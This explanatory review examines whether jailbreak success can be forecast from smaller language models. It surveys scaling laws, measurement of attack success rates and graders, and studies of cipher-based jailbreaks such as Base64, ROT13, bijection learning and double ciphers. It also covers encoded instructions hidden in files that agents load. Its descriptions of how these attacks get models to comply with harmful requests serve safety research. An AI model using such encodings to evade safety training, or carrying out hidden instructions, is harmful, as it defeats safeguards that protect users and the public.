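# Forecasting which safety failures worsen as language models scale

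## What does it mean to forecast a safety failure from smaller models?

Large language models are neural networks that developers train in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. During post-training, much of which is now reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, following instructions and refusing requests for dangerous help. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse.

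Researchers measure jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, given a stated number of tries and a stated grader (the person or program that judges the answers). The rate means little without those two conditions. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, a tester who allows one try reports 1%, while a tester who allows a hundred and counts any success reports 63%. The rate also depends on which requests are tested. One evaluation reported its highest success rates, above 80%, for requests about political activities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) objects that those requests did not represent the misuse that the company's policy forbids.

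Developers want to know which jailbreaks will work on a model before they train it, or at least before they release it, and the affordable evidence comes from smaller models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that training one model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) takes as much compute as training 1,024 models with 34 million parameters, if the training data grow in proportion to model size.

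Some attacks work only if the target model has a particular skill. An encoding attack, for instance, puts the harmful request in a cipher. A model too weak to read the cipher answers with nonsense, and the grader marks the attack as failed. This result gives no evidence about whether a successor that reads the cipher easily would resist the attack.

### Scaling laws for loss

One quantity does extrapolate well from small models to large ones. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen: it is the average, over all tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity, which often stands in for loss, is the exponential of the same number. Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that this loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the usual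 formula in 2022:

$$\mathcal{L}(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters, $d$ is the amount of training data, and the Greek letters are constants that researchers fit to finished training runs. The constant $\epsilon$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow.

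Training compute $c$, the number of arithmetic operations in the run, is proportional to $p \times d$. For a fixed budget, the best split between parameters and data keeps the two shrinking terms in a constant ratio, and a little algebra then gives

$$\mathcal{L} - \epsilon \propto c^{-\frac{\iota\kappa}{\iota+\kappa}}$$

Every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining removable loss. If both exponents were 0.3, that fraction would be about 29%. Plotting removable loss against compute on logarithmic axes gives a straight line, which is easy to extend.

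Even this line must be fitted with care, although it describes the most predictable quantity in the field. Kaplan's group and Hoffmann's group reached opposite conclusions about how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data, and later researchers traced the disagreement to details of method that mostly affect small models. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. They saw no law when they tried only four training configurations per size, but with 256 the law was accurate and held for about one order of magnitude. When they extrapolated further, small sampling errors grew, and independent estimates of $\epsilon$ varied wildly.

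### From a smooth loss to a single behaviour

Loss is an average over very many tokens, and any one behaviour depends on very few of them. A model could learn to use a cipher fluently while its average loss hardly changed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives this averaging as one of two reasons why loss predicts performance on individual tasks poorly. The other is that no simple family of curves fits every task, since performance improves steadily on some, levels off on others and gets worse on others. The paper instead uses a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its token-by-token losses. Over 66 tasks, this cut the average error from 3.56% to 1.99%, which suggests that the token-by-token losses contain some useful information that is lost in the average.

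Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. The other 28 got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to read. The same task could also scale differently in different setups. Performance on a test of common-sense questions changed direction in one research group's models and followed a clean scaling law in another's, though the two groups had used some of the same training text. Changing the held-out text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training corpora looked better. These tasks were ordinary benchmarks rather than jailbreaks, but there is no apparent reason to expect jailbreaks to be more predictable.

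*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies a mechanism that partly explains why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from scale. The paper traces how a model's raw probabilities are converted into its final score. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share dropped to 40% when the probability was measured relative to the wrong options, and fell further when each answer was marked right or wrong.

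Forecasting a model's score on multiple-choice questions requires forecasting the probabilities it gives to the wrong options, which the scaling law for loss does not cover. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model is better at predicting the right answer, as the scaling law would lead one to expect, but it gets wrong a question that the small model got right.

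Refusal probably works the same way. Whether a model refuses depends on how likely it is to begin by declining rather than by helping, and a smooth average over all text does not determine which is more likely. Schaeffer and colleagues studied only multiple-choice questions, so this extends their result beyond what they tested.

### Smaller in what sense?

A forecaster also has to put something on the horizontal axis, and there are at least five candidates:

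- the number of parameters
- training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP)
- pretraining loss
- capability, as measured by a benchmark or by an index of several
- the amount of reasoning a model does at answer time, before it commits to a reply

These have mostly improved together over the history of the field, but exceptions are common enough that a forecast can be wrong if it treats them as one thing.

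Compute predicts ability only loosely, because developers can divide the same amount of it differently between parameters and data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that the choice of pretraining text also changes task performance at the same compute. Better training methods weaken the link further. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. Anyone who had drawn a trend against compute would have been right that models were improving but would have put those models in the wrong place on it.

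Comparing models by loss solves part of this problem. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that two models with equal loss have equal capabilities, whatever their size or architecture, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed loss as a shared yardstick of progress and published the company's own figures (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Within two weeks, Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, pointed out that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

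OpenAI's models show that capability can differ widely at almost the same loss. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but Faisal reports scores of 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3, at about 0.876, but its score of 137 is well below o3's. Kaplan interprets loss as giving "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

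Models can also become more capable by reasoning before they answer. According to the research group Epoch AI, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

The axes also move at different times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. A chart of a jailbreak's success against loss would therefore show almost three years of models in a narrow vertical band and a few months of later models spread across most of the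 horizontal axis.

Using loss as the only axis has a more basic problem for safety failures. Developers teach refusal mainly in post-training, so loss leaves out the stage that most affects whether a model complies. Pachocki concedes the general point. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists caveats from his essay, including progress outside pretraining and the gap between perplexity and any evaluation one could act on. Mowshowitz quotes a blunter remark about the published curve from the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

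### Three factors in a successful attack

Since capability and safety training can move separately, it helps to keep them separate in the arithmetic. For an attack to succeed, the model must understand it, comply with it and give an answer that is of some use:

attack success = chance the model understands the attack × chance it complies, given that it understands × chance the answer is useful, given that it complies

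Take three imaginary models. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Understands | Complies, if it understands | Useful, if it complies | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.009 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.17 |

Understanding and usefulness depend on the model's capability, while compliance depends on safety training, which a developer can strengthen or weaken without changing the model's size. From the small model to the medium one, the attack became twenty times as successful even though safety training improved slightly. From the medium model to the large one, compliance fell by more than half, but attack success barely changed because gains in capability offset nearly all of that improvement. If compliance had stayed at 0.5, the large model's attack success rate would have been 0.43.

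No curve through the first two totals would have given the third. The total is also ambiguous. A strong model that understands 95% of the attacks, complies with about 1% of those and gives useful answers 90% of the time has the same success rate as the small model, 0.009. The strong model's rate is low because it refuses almost all the attacks it understands, while the small model rarely understands them at all. A tester can tell the two apart by sending harmless messages in the same cipher and checking whether the model can read them.

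The result also depends on the grader. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) discusses the distinction between breaking a safeguard and giving an informative, reliable answer. A grader who counts every broken safeguard as a success leaves usefulness out of the product. The three imaginary models then score 0.03, 0.30 and 0.19, so the step from medium to large looks like a clear safety gain, while a stricter grader who includes usefulness finds almost none.

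The split between capability and compliance is less clean than it looks in the table. Compliance can depend on capability, because a stronger model may recognise a disguised request as harmful where a weaker one would have answered without noticing the harm. And if a developer trained refusal only on plain requests, a model's compliance on ordinary tests is a poor estimate of its compliance with encoded requests.

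### Direction, onset and rate

Predicting a failure can mean predicting the direction of a trend, such as whether an attack will work better or worse on the next model. It can also mean predicting the failure's onset, which is the scale at which it first appears, or how often it happens after that and how bad it is when it does.

A formula from Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, makes the difference concrete. They study emergence, in which an ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and they describe performance as a function of loss $L$:

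$$\text{Perf} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

While the loss is above $E$, performance stays at $B$, the level of random guessing. Once the loss drops below $E$, the onset, performance changes with slope $A$. The sign of $A$ gives the direction of the change, and the rate depends on its size. If every model available for testing still performs at $B$, their scores give a good estimate of $B$, but they show only that $E$ is below any loss yet reached, and they contain no information about $A$. Testing more models of the same kind does not help. Snell and colleagues note that highly accurate forecasts become possible once some models have passed the onset, but they knew of no established method for predicting before then when an ability would appear, if it ever did.

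The forecasts also inform different decisions. Forecasting the direction is enough to decide which tests to keep running on each new model. A developer needs to forecast the onset to have a safeguard ready in time, and the rate and severity to decide how much monitoring to pay for.

The forecasts described so far are for a different model from the one tested. A developer can also forecast failures in the same model over more queries, because a test may use a thousand prompts and a released product may receive a million in a day. If a thousand independent test queries produce no failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at the usual 95% confidence), which would mean 3,000 failures in a million similar queries. This second kind of forecast concerns rare events in an existing model whose skills don't change.

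Whether more queries can make up for a model's lack of skill depends on whether it fails on the same messages every time. The small model in the table understands 5% of attacks. Suppose it has a 5% chance of decoding any given message on each try, and the rest of the attack also depends on chance each time. A hundred tries per request would then raise the attack success rate from 0.9% to about 60%. If the model instead always decodes the easiest 5% of messages and never the others, no number of tries will raise the rate above 5%, and the attacker would need a more capable model to exceed it.

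## Why do some attacks work only on more capable models?

In 2023 OpenAI offered two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the clearly stronger GPT-4, so researchers could try the same attacks on both. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried about 30 jailbreaks on these models and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own safety testing. They labelled each answer by hand as a refusal, an on-topic response or unclear. The unclear group included answers from models that had not understood the request.

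One of the jailbreaks put the request in Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. It worked on 3% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 34% of requests to GPT-4. Outcomes were unclear for 91% of the GPT-3.5 Turbo requests and none of the GPT-4 requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed on a harmless request in Base64, so the attack rarely worked on it because it couldn't read the encoding.

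Converted to counts, the percentages show that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a clear response to only three of the 32 requests, refusing two and complying with one. GPT-4 gave a clear response to all 32, refusing 21 and complying with 11. Each model therefore complied with about a third of the requests it evidently understood. Three requests are far too few to estimate a rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the counts are consistent with GPT-4 being no more willing to help and differing only in its ability to read the requests.

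Other attacks worked less often on the more capable model. A popular role-play jailbreak worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but 75% of requests to GPT-4, and another fell from 97% to 50%. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale changes where a model is vulnerable and can add new vulnerabilities. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, but they thought GPT-5 might be able to.

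A month later, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) published a similar comparison in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* and separately measured how well the models could read each cipher. People checked 50 answers per cipher, counting those that were natural and relevant to the question as valid. With a Caesar cipher that shifted each letter three places, none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were valid, compared with 94% of GPT-4's. In Morse code, the figures were 0% and 86%. On a larger set of questions about crime, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 73% of the time in the Caesar cipher and 55% of the time in Morse code.

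Both models could handle questions written as ASCII codes, the numbers that computers use for characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were valid 48% of the time and unsafe 37% of the time, compared with 100% and 68% for GPT-4. Dividing the unsafe share by the valid share gives 78% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68% for GPT-4, but only roughly, because the two shares come from different samples. Here too, the stronger model failed more often because it could read more of the questions, not because it refused fewer of those it could read.

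Three of the paper's results complicate this:

- Claude 2 gave valid answers to 96% of the ASCII questions and none of them were unsafe.
- When the questions were in Chinese and written as Unicode numbers, GPT-4 gave more valid answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo but fewer unsafe ones about crime, 11% against 27%.
- In one condition the prompt mentioned a secret code, but all the text was in ordinary English. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 71% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 38%, although neither had anything to decode.

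The Claude 2 result means that a model can read encoded text and still refuse everything harmful in it. The ordinary-English condition suggests that part of GPT-4's weakness had nothing to do with ciphers. Yuan and colleagues attribute that part to GPT-4 following instructions more closely.

They also invented ciphers that replaced each letter with another according to a random rule. These failed even with more than ten worked examples, and the paper concludes that character-level ciphers absent from the pretraining data "cannot work". If this limit had held, a developer could have listed the codes that appear on the internet and trained the model to refuse harmful requests in each of them.

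### A code with adjustable difficulty

In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) generated a new random code for every attempt and taught it to the model within the conversation. Each code was a bijection, or one-to-one mapping, so each coded letter stood for exactly one real letter. The attack relied on in-context learning, which means picking up a skill from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's parameters. Stronger models are better at this. The lesson took 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, so the model also had to be able to take in that much text. The attack worked on all five commercial models in the main experiment.

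The attacker can set the difficulty of the code by choosing how many letters to replace and what to replace them with. The paper calls the number of replaced letters dispersion, which ranges from 0 (plain English) to 26 (every letter replaced). Models learn letter substitutes fairly easily, but numbers are harder, and longer numbers are harder still.

Huang and colleagues gradually increased the dispersion, the number of letters the code changes, on two of the weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and sorted the failed attempts by type. With few letters changed, the models learned the code and refused. As more letters changed, refusals fell to zero and attack success rose. With still more changed, success also fell to zero because the models began repeating meaningless words and phrases or returned the question with a generic offer of help. The attack worked best at intermediate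 difficulty, where the code was strange enough to avoid refusals but simple enough for the model to use.

The researchers then measured how much ability a model loses by working in code. They gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and scores fell steadily as the codes got harder. For each model and each code, they plotted this score against attack success on 35 harmful requests, with six tries per request. The horizontal axis measures how much of a model's capability is left while it uses a particular code, not its general capability, so one model appears at many points along the axis.

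For the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, the points for each model form an arch. On the left, in what the paper calls the scaling regime, the codes are so hard that the model can barely function. Easier codes restore its abilities and raise attack success. On the right, in the saturated regime, the codes are close to plain English. Making them easier still raises the exam score, but the model starts refusing again and attack success falls.

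Google's Gemini models were the exception. Attack success on them kept rising as the codes got easier. Huang and colleagues do not explain this, but the right-hand side of the arch depends on refusals returning, and the most likely explanation is that the Gemini models refused so rarely that disguising a request hurt the attack more than it helped. If so, capability produces only the rising half of the arch, and safety training produces the falling half, which may be absent in a model with weak refusals.

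### Are stronger models "more severely jailbroken"?

That phrase comes from the paper's abstract, and the plot gives it some support because the more capable model in each family had the higher peak. The pattern is less clear in the main results, which cover the 320 test requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini first flagged harmful answers, and people then removed any that were not practical, factually correct and specific. The last column gives the share of requests for which at least one of 11 previously published encodings worked.

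| Model | Success of bijection learning | Tries per request | Success of 11 older encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 20 | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 20 | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20 | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1% | 36 | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 40 | 28.1% |

Haiku, the weakest of the Claude models, has an attack success rate in the middle of the group. Its rate differs from 3.5 Sonnet's by 4.2 points, which could be chance, because with 320 requests each rate has a standard error of about two to three points. The five-point gap between the two OpenAI models is no more certain, and it runs against the claim that more capable models are more vulnerable, because GPT-4o is the stronger model and resisted better even with more tries. The clearest gaps are between the two companies. GPT-4o's rate is 23 points below Haiku's despite twice as many tries,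 and lower capability is not a plausible explanation.

The unequal number of tries matters because success rates near 100% can hide how quickly an attack succeeded. On a smaller set of 50 requests, the attack reached 94% on Opus with 6 tries and 92% on Haiku with 21. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 37% for Opus and 11% for Haiku. These figures are rough because real requests differ in difficulty, but they favour the paper's claim in a way that the final rates do not. The same calculation for the OpenAI models gives about 4% per try for GPT-4o-mini and 3% for GPT-4o, which goes against the claim.

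*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found that changing the number and arrangement of tries reversed the ranking of two attacks. Sampling 100 answers to each request, with no attack, produced a harmful answer for 50% of requests even under a strict grader. Those results came from small open models, and repetition can't fully explain the success of bijection learning. Huang and colleagues gave the same number of tries to PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, and it succeeded on only 10% to 25% of the HarmBench requests.

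The paper establishes that capability gave the strongest models of 2024 little or no protection, but not that vulnerability rises with capability in general. "Severely" could also refer to how useful the harmful answers are rather than how often the attack succeeds.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Across the same three Claude models, the combined success rate of the older encodings fell from 39.7% to 27.8% to 20.9%, while bijection learning stayed near 80%. The older encodings are fixed attacks, which are the same for every model, whereas bijection learning is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker tunes the code to the target. For example, Huang and colleagues used harder codes on Opus and 3.5 Sonnet than on Haiku.

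Write $S(d, c)$ for the success rate of a code of difficulty $d$ on a model of capability $c$. A fixed attack keeps one difficulty $d_0$, and an adaptive attack uses whichever difficulty works best:

$$\text{fixed}(c) = S(d_0, c) \qquad\qquad \text{adaptive}(c) = \max_{d}\, S(d, c)$$

Suppose developers release a series of increasingly capable models. A fixed attack, which always uses the same code, fails at first because no model can read the code. Its success rises once models can read it, and may fall again when they read it so easily that they treat it much like plain English and refuse. An adaptive attack switches to a harder code with each release. Given the same number of tries, it can never do worse than a fixed attack that uses one of the codes available to it, and it can keep working long after each individual code has become less effective.

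A developer who reran the same 11 encodings on each new Claude model would have seen the failure rate fall by about half and might have concluded that the problem was going away. Part of the gap between the two attacks exists because one had 11 tries and the other had 20. On the OpenAI models, the older encodings' success rate rose from 15.3% on GPT-4o-mini to 28.1% on GPT-4o. Perhaps the OpenAI models were still on the rising side of the curve and the Claude models were past the peak, but two or three models per company are too few to tell.

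*When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) varied difficulty in another way, by putting one cipher on top of another. The second cipher helped the attacker against GPT-4o, which could cope with the added difficulty. The best single cipher worked on 40% of 50 requests, and the best double cipher on 78%. Gemini 1.5 Flash could hardly decode the double ciphers, and the attack's success rate fell from 66% to 32%.

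Many codes are probably still too hard for current models to learn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost its abilities entirely when each letter was replaced with a four- or five-digit number, but Huang and colleagues expect future models to learn codes that the models they tested could not.

Adaptive attacks can succeed so often that they no longer distinguish between models. Wei and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of 28 attacks worked on it, and by that standard GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 each failed on all 32 requests. The number of tries needed would have been a better measure of which model was easiest to break.

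### What happens on models too weak for the code

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) repeated bijection learning on three small open models, with 36 versions of the attack and 100 HarmBench requests. On Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B, every version that changed 13 or more letters scored 0%. Versions that changed eight letters scored 2% to 8%.

The paper's headline rates are much higher, at 52% for Qwen3-0.6B and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B, but those come from versions of the attack that changed no letters and left the request in plain English. Encoding the request made the attack less effective on these models. This is the expected result on the left-hand side of the arch, but the study can't confirm the rest of the arch because it included no strong model.

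On Mistral-7B, the third model Maple and colleagues tested, versions of the code that changed 13 or more letters succeeded 15% to 28% of the time when the model had seen one example, and almost never when it had seen more. This is puzzling, because a skill learned from examples should not get worse with more of them. Some of these successes may be grading errors, since Maple and colleagues used an automated grader without the human check that Huang and colleagues used.

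None of this shows whether an attack failed because the model refused or because it didn't understand the request. Maddula (2026) counted failures to understand separately in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*. The study tested five open models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests, written in plain text and disguised in several ways. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 22.87% of the plain-text requests and 0.13% of the Base64 requests, but they failed to understand 65.60% of the Base64 requests.

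The study also compared responses to the same requests in plain text and Base64. Of the 343 requests that the models complied with in plain text, 299 led to misunderstandings in Base64, 34 to safe responses and 10 to answers too garbled to classify. Mistral 7B, which complied with 91% of the plain requests, often wrote that it had decoded the Base64 message and then answered a different question. For example, it responded to a request for help with a cyberattack by giving a recipe for tomato sauce.

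These numbers are probably somewhat too high. The automated grader chose "failed to understand" more often than the human who checked it. There were no harmless encoded messages for comparison either, so the study can't separate general trouble with Base64 from something specific to harmful requests. And Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five, responded safely to 83% of the encoded requests, so being small does not always mean being unable to read Base64. (Some of those responses may have been refusals of a message the model had only half understood, since Maddula counted any short refusal as safe.)

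A finding that a model can't use a code depends on how hard the tester tried to teach it. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, reports that arbitrary ciphers produced gibberish on an earlier generation of models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, but got past the safety training of some newer ones. Rivasseau presents this as a new kind of attack, but Huang and colleagues had already made it work in 2024 on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both weaker than Gemini 2.5. Both results could be right if the teaching differed enough. Yuan and colleagues' "cannot work" may also reflect both GPT-4's ability and how they taught it.

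### Models that read the code and still refuse

Handa and colleagues compare understanding and compliance most directly, because they recorded how often each model decoded a request correctly and how often the attack succeeded. A later version of the paper adds GPT-5. The table gives their results for a cipher that replaces words with other words, next to the success rate for the same requests in plain English. All the requests included an extra sentence intended to nudge the model towards answering.

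| Model | Success in plain English | Decoded the cipher | Success in the cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 90% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 82% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 92% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 58% | 0% |

Four of the models decoded at least 90% of the requests in this cipher, but attack success among them ranged from 26% to 88%. For this cipher, that clearly contradicts the claim by Handa and colleagues that models better at decoding are more vulnerable. They themselves observe that when two models decode equally well, the bigger one tends to be safer.

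The cipher attack succeeded most often on Llama 3.1 8B, but that model complied with two thirds of the requests in plain English, so the encoding added only 22 percentage points. It added 40 points on GPT-4o and 58 on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Encoding helps an attacker most when a model refuses reliably in plain English and can also read the code, a combination that is more common among stronger models.

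GPT-5 decoded 80% of requests in ROT13, the cipher that Wei and colleagues had wondered about, and complied with none of them. Double ciphers raised its compliance rate to at most 8% (4 of 50 requests). One model is limited evidence, but it shows that a developer can keep compliance low as its models get better at decoding.

Exact decoding is too strict a test of understanding. When the words in requests were spelled backwards, Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly decoded only 8% of the requests, but the attack succeeded on 66%. A manual check showed that models often recovered part of a sentence and guessed the rest. Estimating compliance by dividing attack success by decoding rate can therefore give a result above 100%, as it does here.

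More recent models show the same gap between reading an instruction and acting on it. *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (Chen, Chen and Yu, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks for a user. The researchers hid encoded instructions in files that the agents loaded, and recorded separately whether an agent decoded an instruction and whether it carried it out. The open model Qwen3.8-27B decoded most of the instructions written in a simple cipher but carried out very few of them.

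Two Claude models differed in the opposite direction from GPT-5 and its predecessors. With the simple cipher, Haiku 5.5 and the stronger Sonnet 5.5 recovered the hidden instructions about equally often, but Haiku then ignored nearly all of them, while Sonnet carried out about a third. When Chen and colleagues added another layer of encryption, Haiku never recovered the full instruction, and Sonnet seldom acted on those it recovered. These results don't measure jailbreaks, because an agent obeying a stranger's hidden instruction is a different failure from a chatbot answering a harmful question. But they are evidence against a simple link between decoding ability and compliance.

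### Unfamiliar inputs or an overloaded model?

An encoded request can work as an attack on a strong model because the model can read the code, but that doesn't explain why the model fails to refuse a request it would have refused in English. There are two main proposals for why this happens.

Wei and colleagues call their explanation mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers an enormous range of text, including Base64, while safety training covers a much narrower range, mostly in ordinary language. A model can use what it learned from pretraining and instruction-following to answer an encoded request, but it has had no practice refusing requests in that form. On this view, larger models are more vulnerable unless their safety training expands too, because they learn more skills that safety training doesn't cover.

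Huang and colleagues propose computational overload as an explanation. A model working in code has to translate the question, think of an answer, translate it back and judge whether the request is harmful, all with a limited amount of computation. If translation uses too much of it, the model judges harmfulness less well. As evidence, they cite the MMLU results, where the models did worse on an unrelated exam as the codes got harder.

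The arch in their plot fits overload, but it fits mismatched generalization just as well. A code that changes more letters is harder to use, and it also looks less like anything in the safety training. Refusals should therefore disappear as dispersion rises whichever explanation is right. To tell them apart, an experiment has to change the difficulty without changing the familiarity, or the reverse:

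| Experiment | If safety training does not reach the code | If the code overloads the model |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model on harmless text in the code until it is fluent | It still complies with harmful requests | It starts refusing them |
| Ask in plain English while the model does a demanding harmless task | It mostly refuses, as usual | It complies more often |
| Ask the model, in code, whether a request is harmful | It can often tell, even when it would comply | It often can't tell |

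If a model fails less often when it reasons for longer before answering, that wouldn't help to choose between the two explanations, because either could account for the improvement. Longer reasoning supplies more computation, but the model will often also write out the decoded request in English, a form familiar from its safety training.

The evidence leans slightly towards mismatched generalization. GPT-4o decoded requests in Base64, ROT13 and the word-swapping cipher between 98% and 100% of the time, but attacks succeeded 10% of the time with Base64, 24% with ROT13 and 40% with the word-swapping cipher. Base64 and ROT13 are well known, so a developer could easily have included them in safety training, whereas Handa and colleagues made up the word-swapping cipher. Equal decoding rates do not prove equal effort, though, and the results differed for the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. It decoded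 the word-swapping cipher every time and complied with 26% of the requests, but decoded ROT13 only 62% of the time and complied with 48%. That looks more like overload, although the grader sometimes marked this model's reasoning as harmful when the model was discussing what not to say.

Wei and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the second one in the table. When they mixed a plainly worded harmful request in with a string of unrelated ones, GPT-4 complied 44% of the time and Claude v1.3 47%. They classified this as an unfamiliar input, since safety training would rarely include such a mixture, but overload could equally explain the result. To separate these explanations, the experiment would need a second task that is demanding but ordinary.

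*Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports that a detector trained on a model's internal activity for unencoded harmful text also picked up encoded harmful text, but only after the model had learned the cipher. So when a model reads a code well, its internal activity does reflect something about the harm in the text, and a failure to refuse does not necessarily mean the model missed that harm. However, the overload explanation concerns models that are struggling, and this model's extra training on the cipher may have made reading it almost effortless. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that complex jailbreaks compete with reasoning for a model's capacity, but does not test this.

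The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a code that works on today's model. If the code overloads the model, a stronger successor should find it easier and start refusing without special effort from the developer, and harder codes should become the danger. If safety training does not cover the code, the successor will read it better and comply just as readily until somebody extends the training. The older encodings' declining success on Claude fits either forecast, because the models became more fluent while Anthropic may also have added well-known codes to its safety training. Comparing Claude 3 Haiku with Claude 3 Opus is a slightly better test, because they belong to the same generation and presumably had similar safety training. The success rate was 12 points lower on Opus, which is mild evidence for overload.

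## Do attacks extract better answers from stronger models?

An attack can get past a model's refusal training and still produce a useless answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data. A grader that looked only for refusal phrases counted the attack as successful on 96.0% of requests, but one that also judged the quality of the answers counted it as successful on 2.7%. The researchers read 50 responses from one model, and 31 only translated the request back into English. If a later model answered such requests properly, the attack would be far more dangerous, but the success rate based on refusal phrases could hardly rise above 96.0%.

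### Grading the quality of the answer

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, ran into this problem when they tried to reproduce a translation attack with a reported success rate of 43% on GPT-4. Most of the answers they got were vacuous or incoherent. They went on to assemble 313 harmful requests with checkable answers, and built a grader called StrongREJECT that scores each response like this:

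$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. Souly and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Checking only for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, about half the scale, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01.

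StrongREJECT still does well against newer graders. It came second of six in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), where it agreed with human labels on 93% of 330 responses from GPT-4o mini. None of those responses was a refusal, but human labelers counted only 73 (22%) as successful jailbreaks.

An attacked model might answer badly because it is still partly refusing or because the attack has made it less able to answer. To isolate the loss of ability, Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks in two settings where refusal wasn't an issue. They applied the jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both settings, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to lower answer quality the most.

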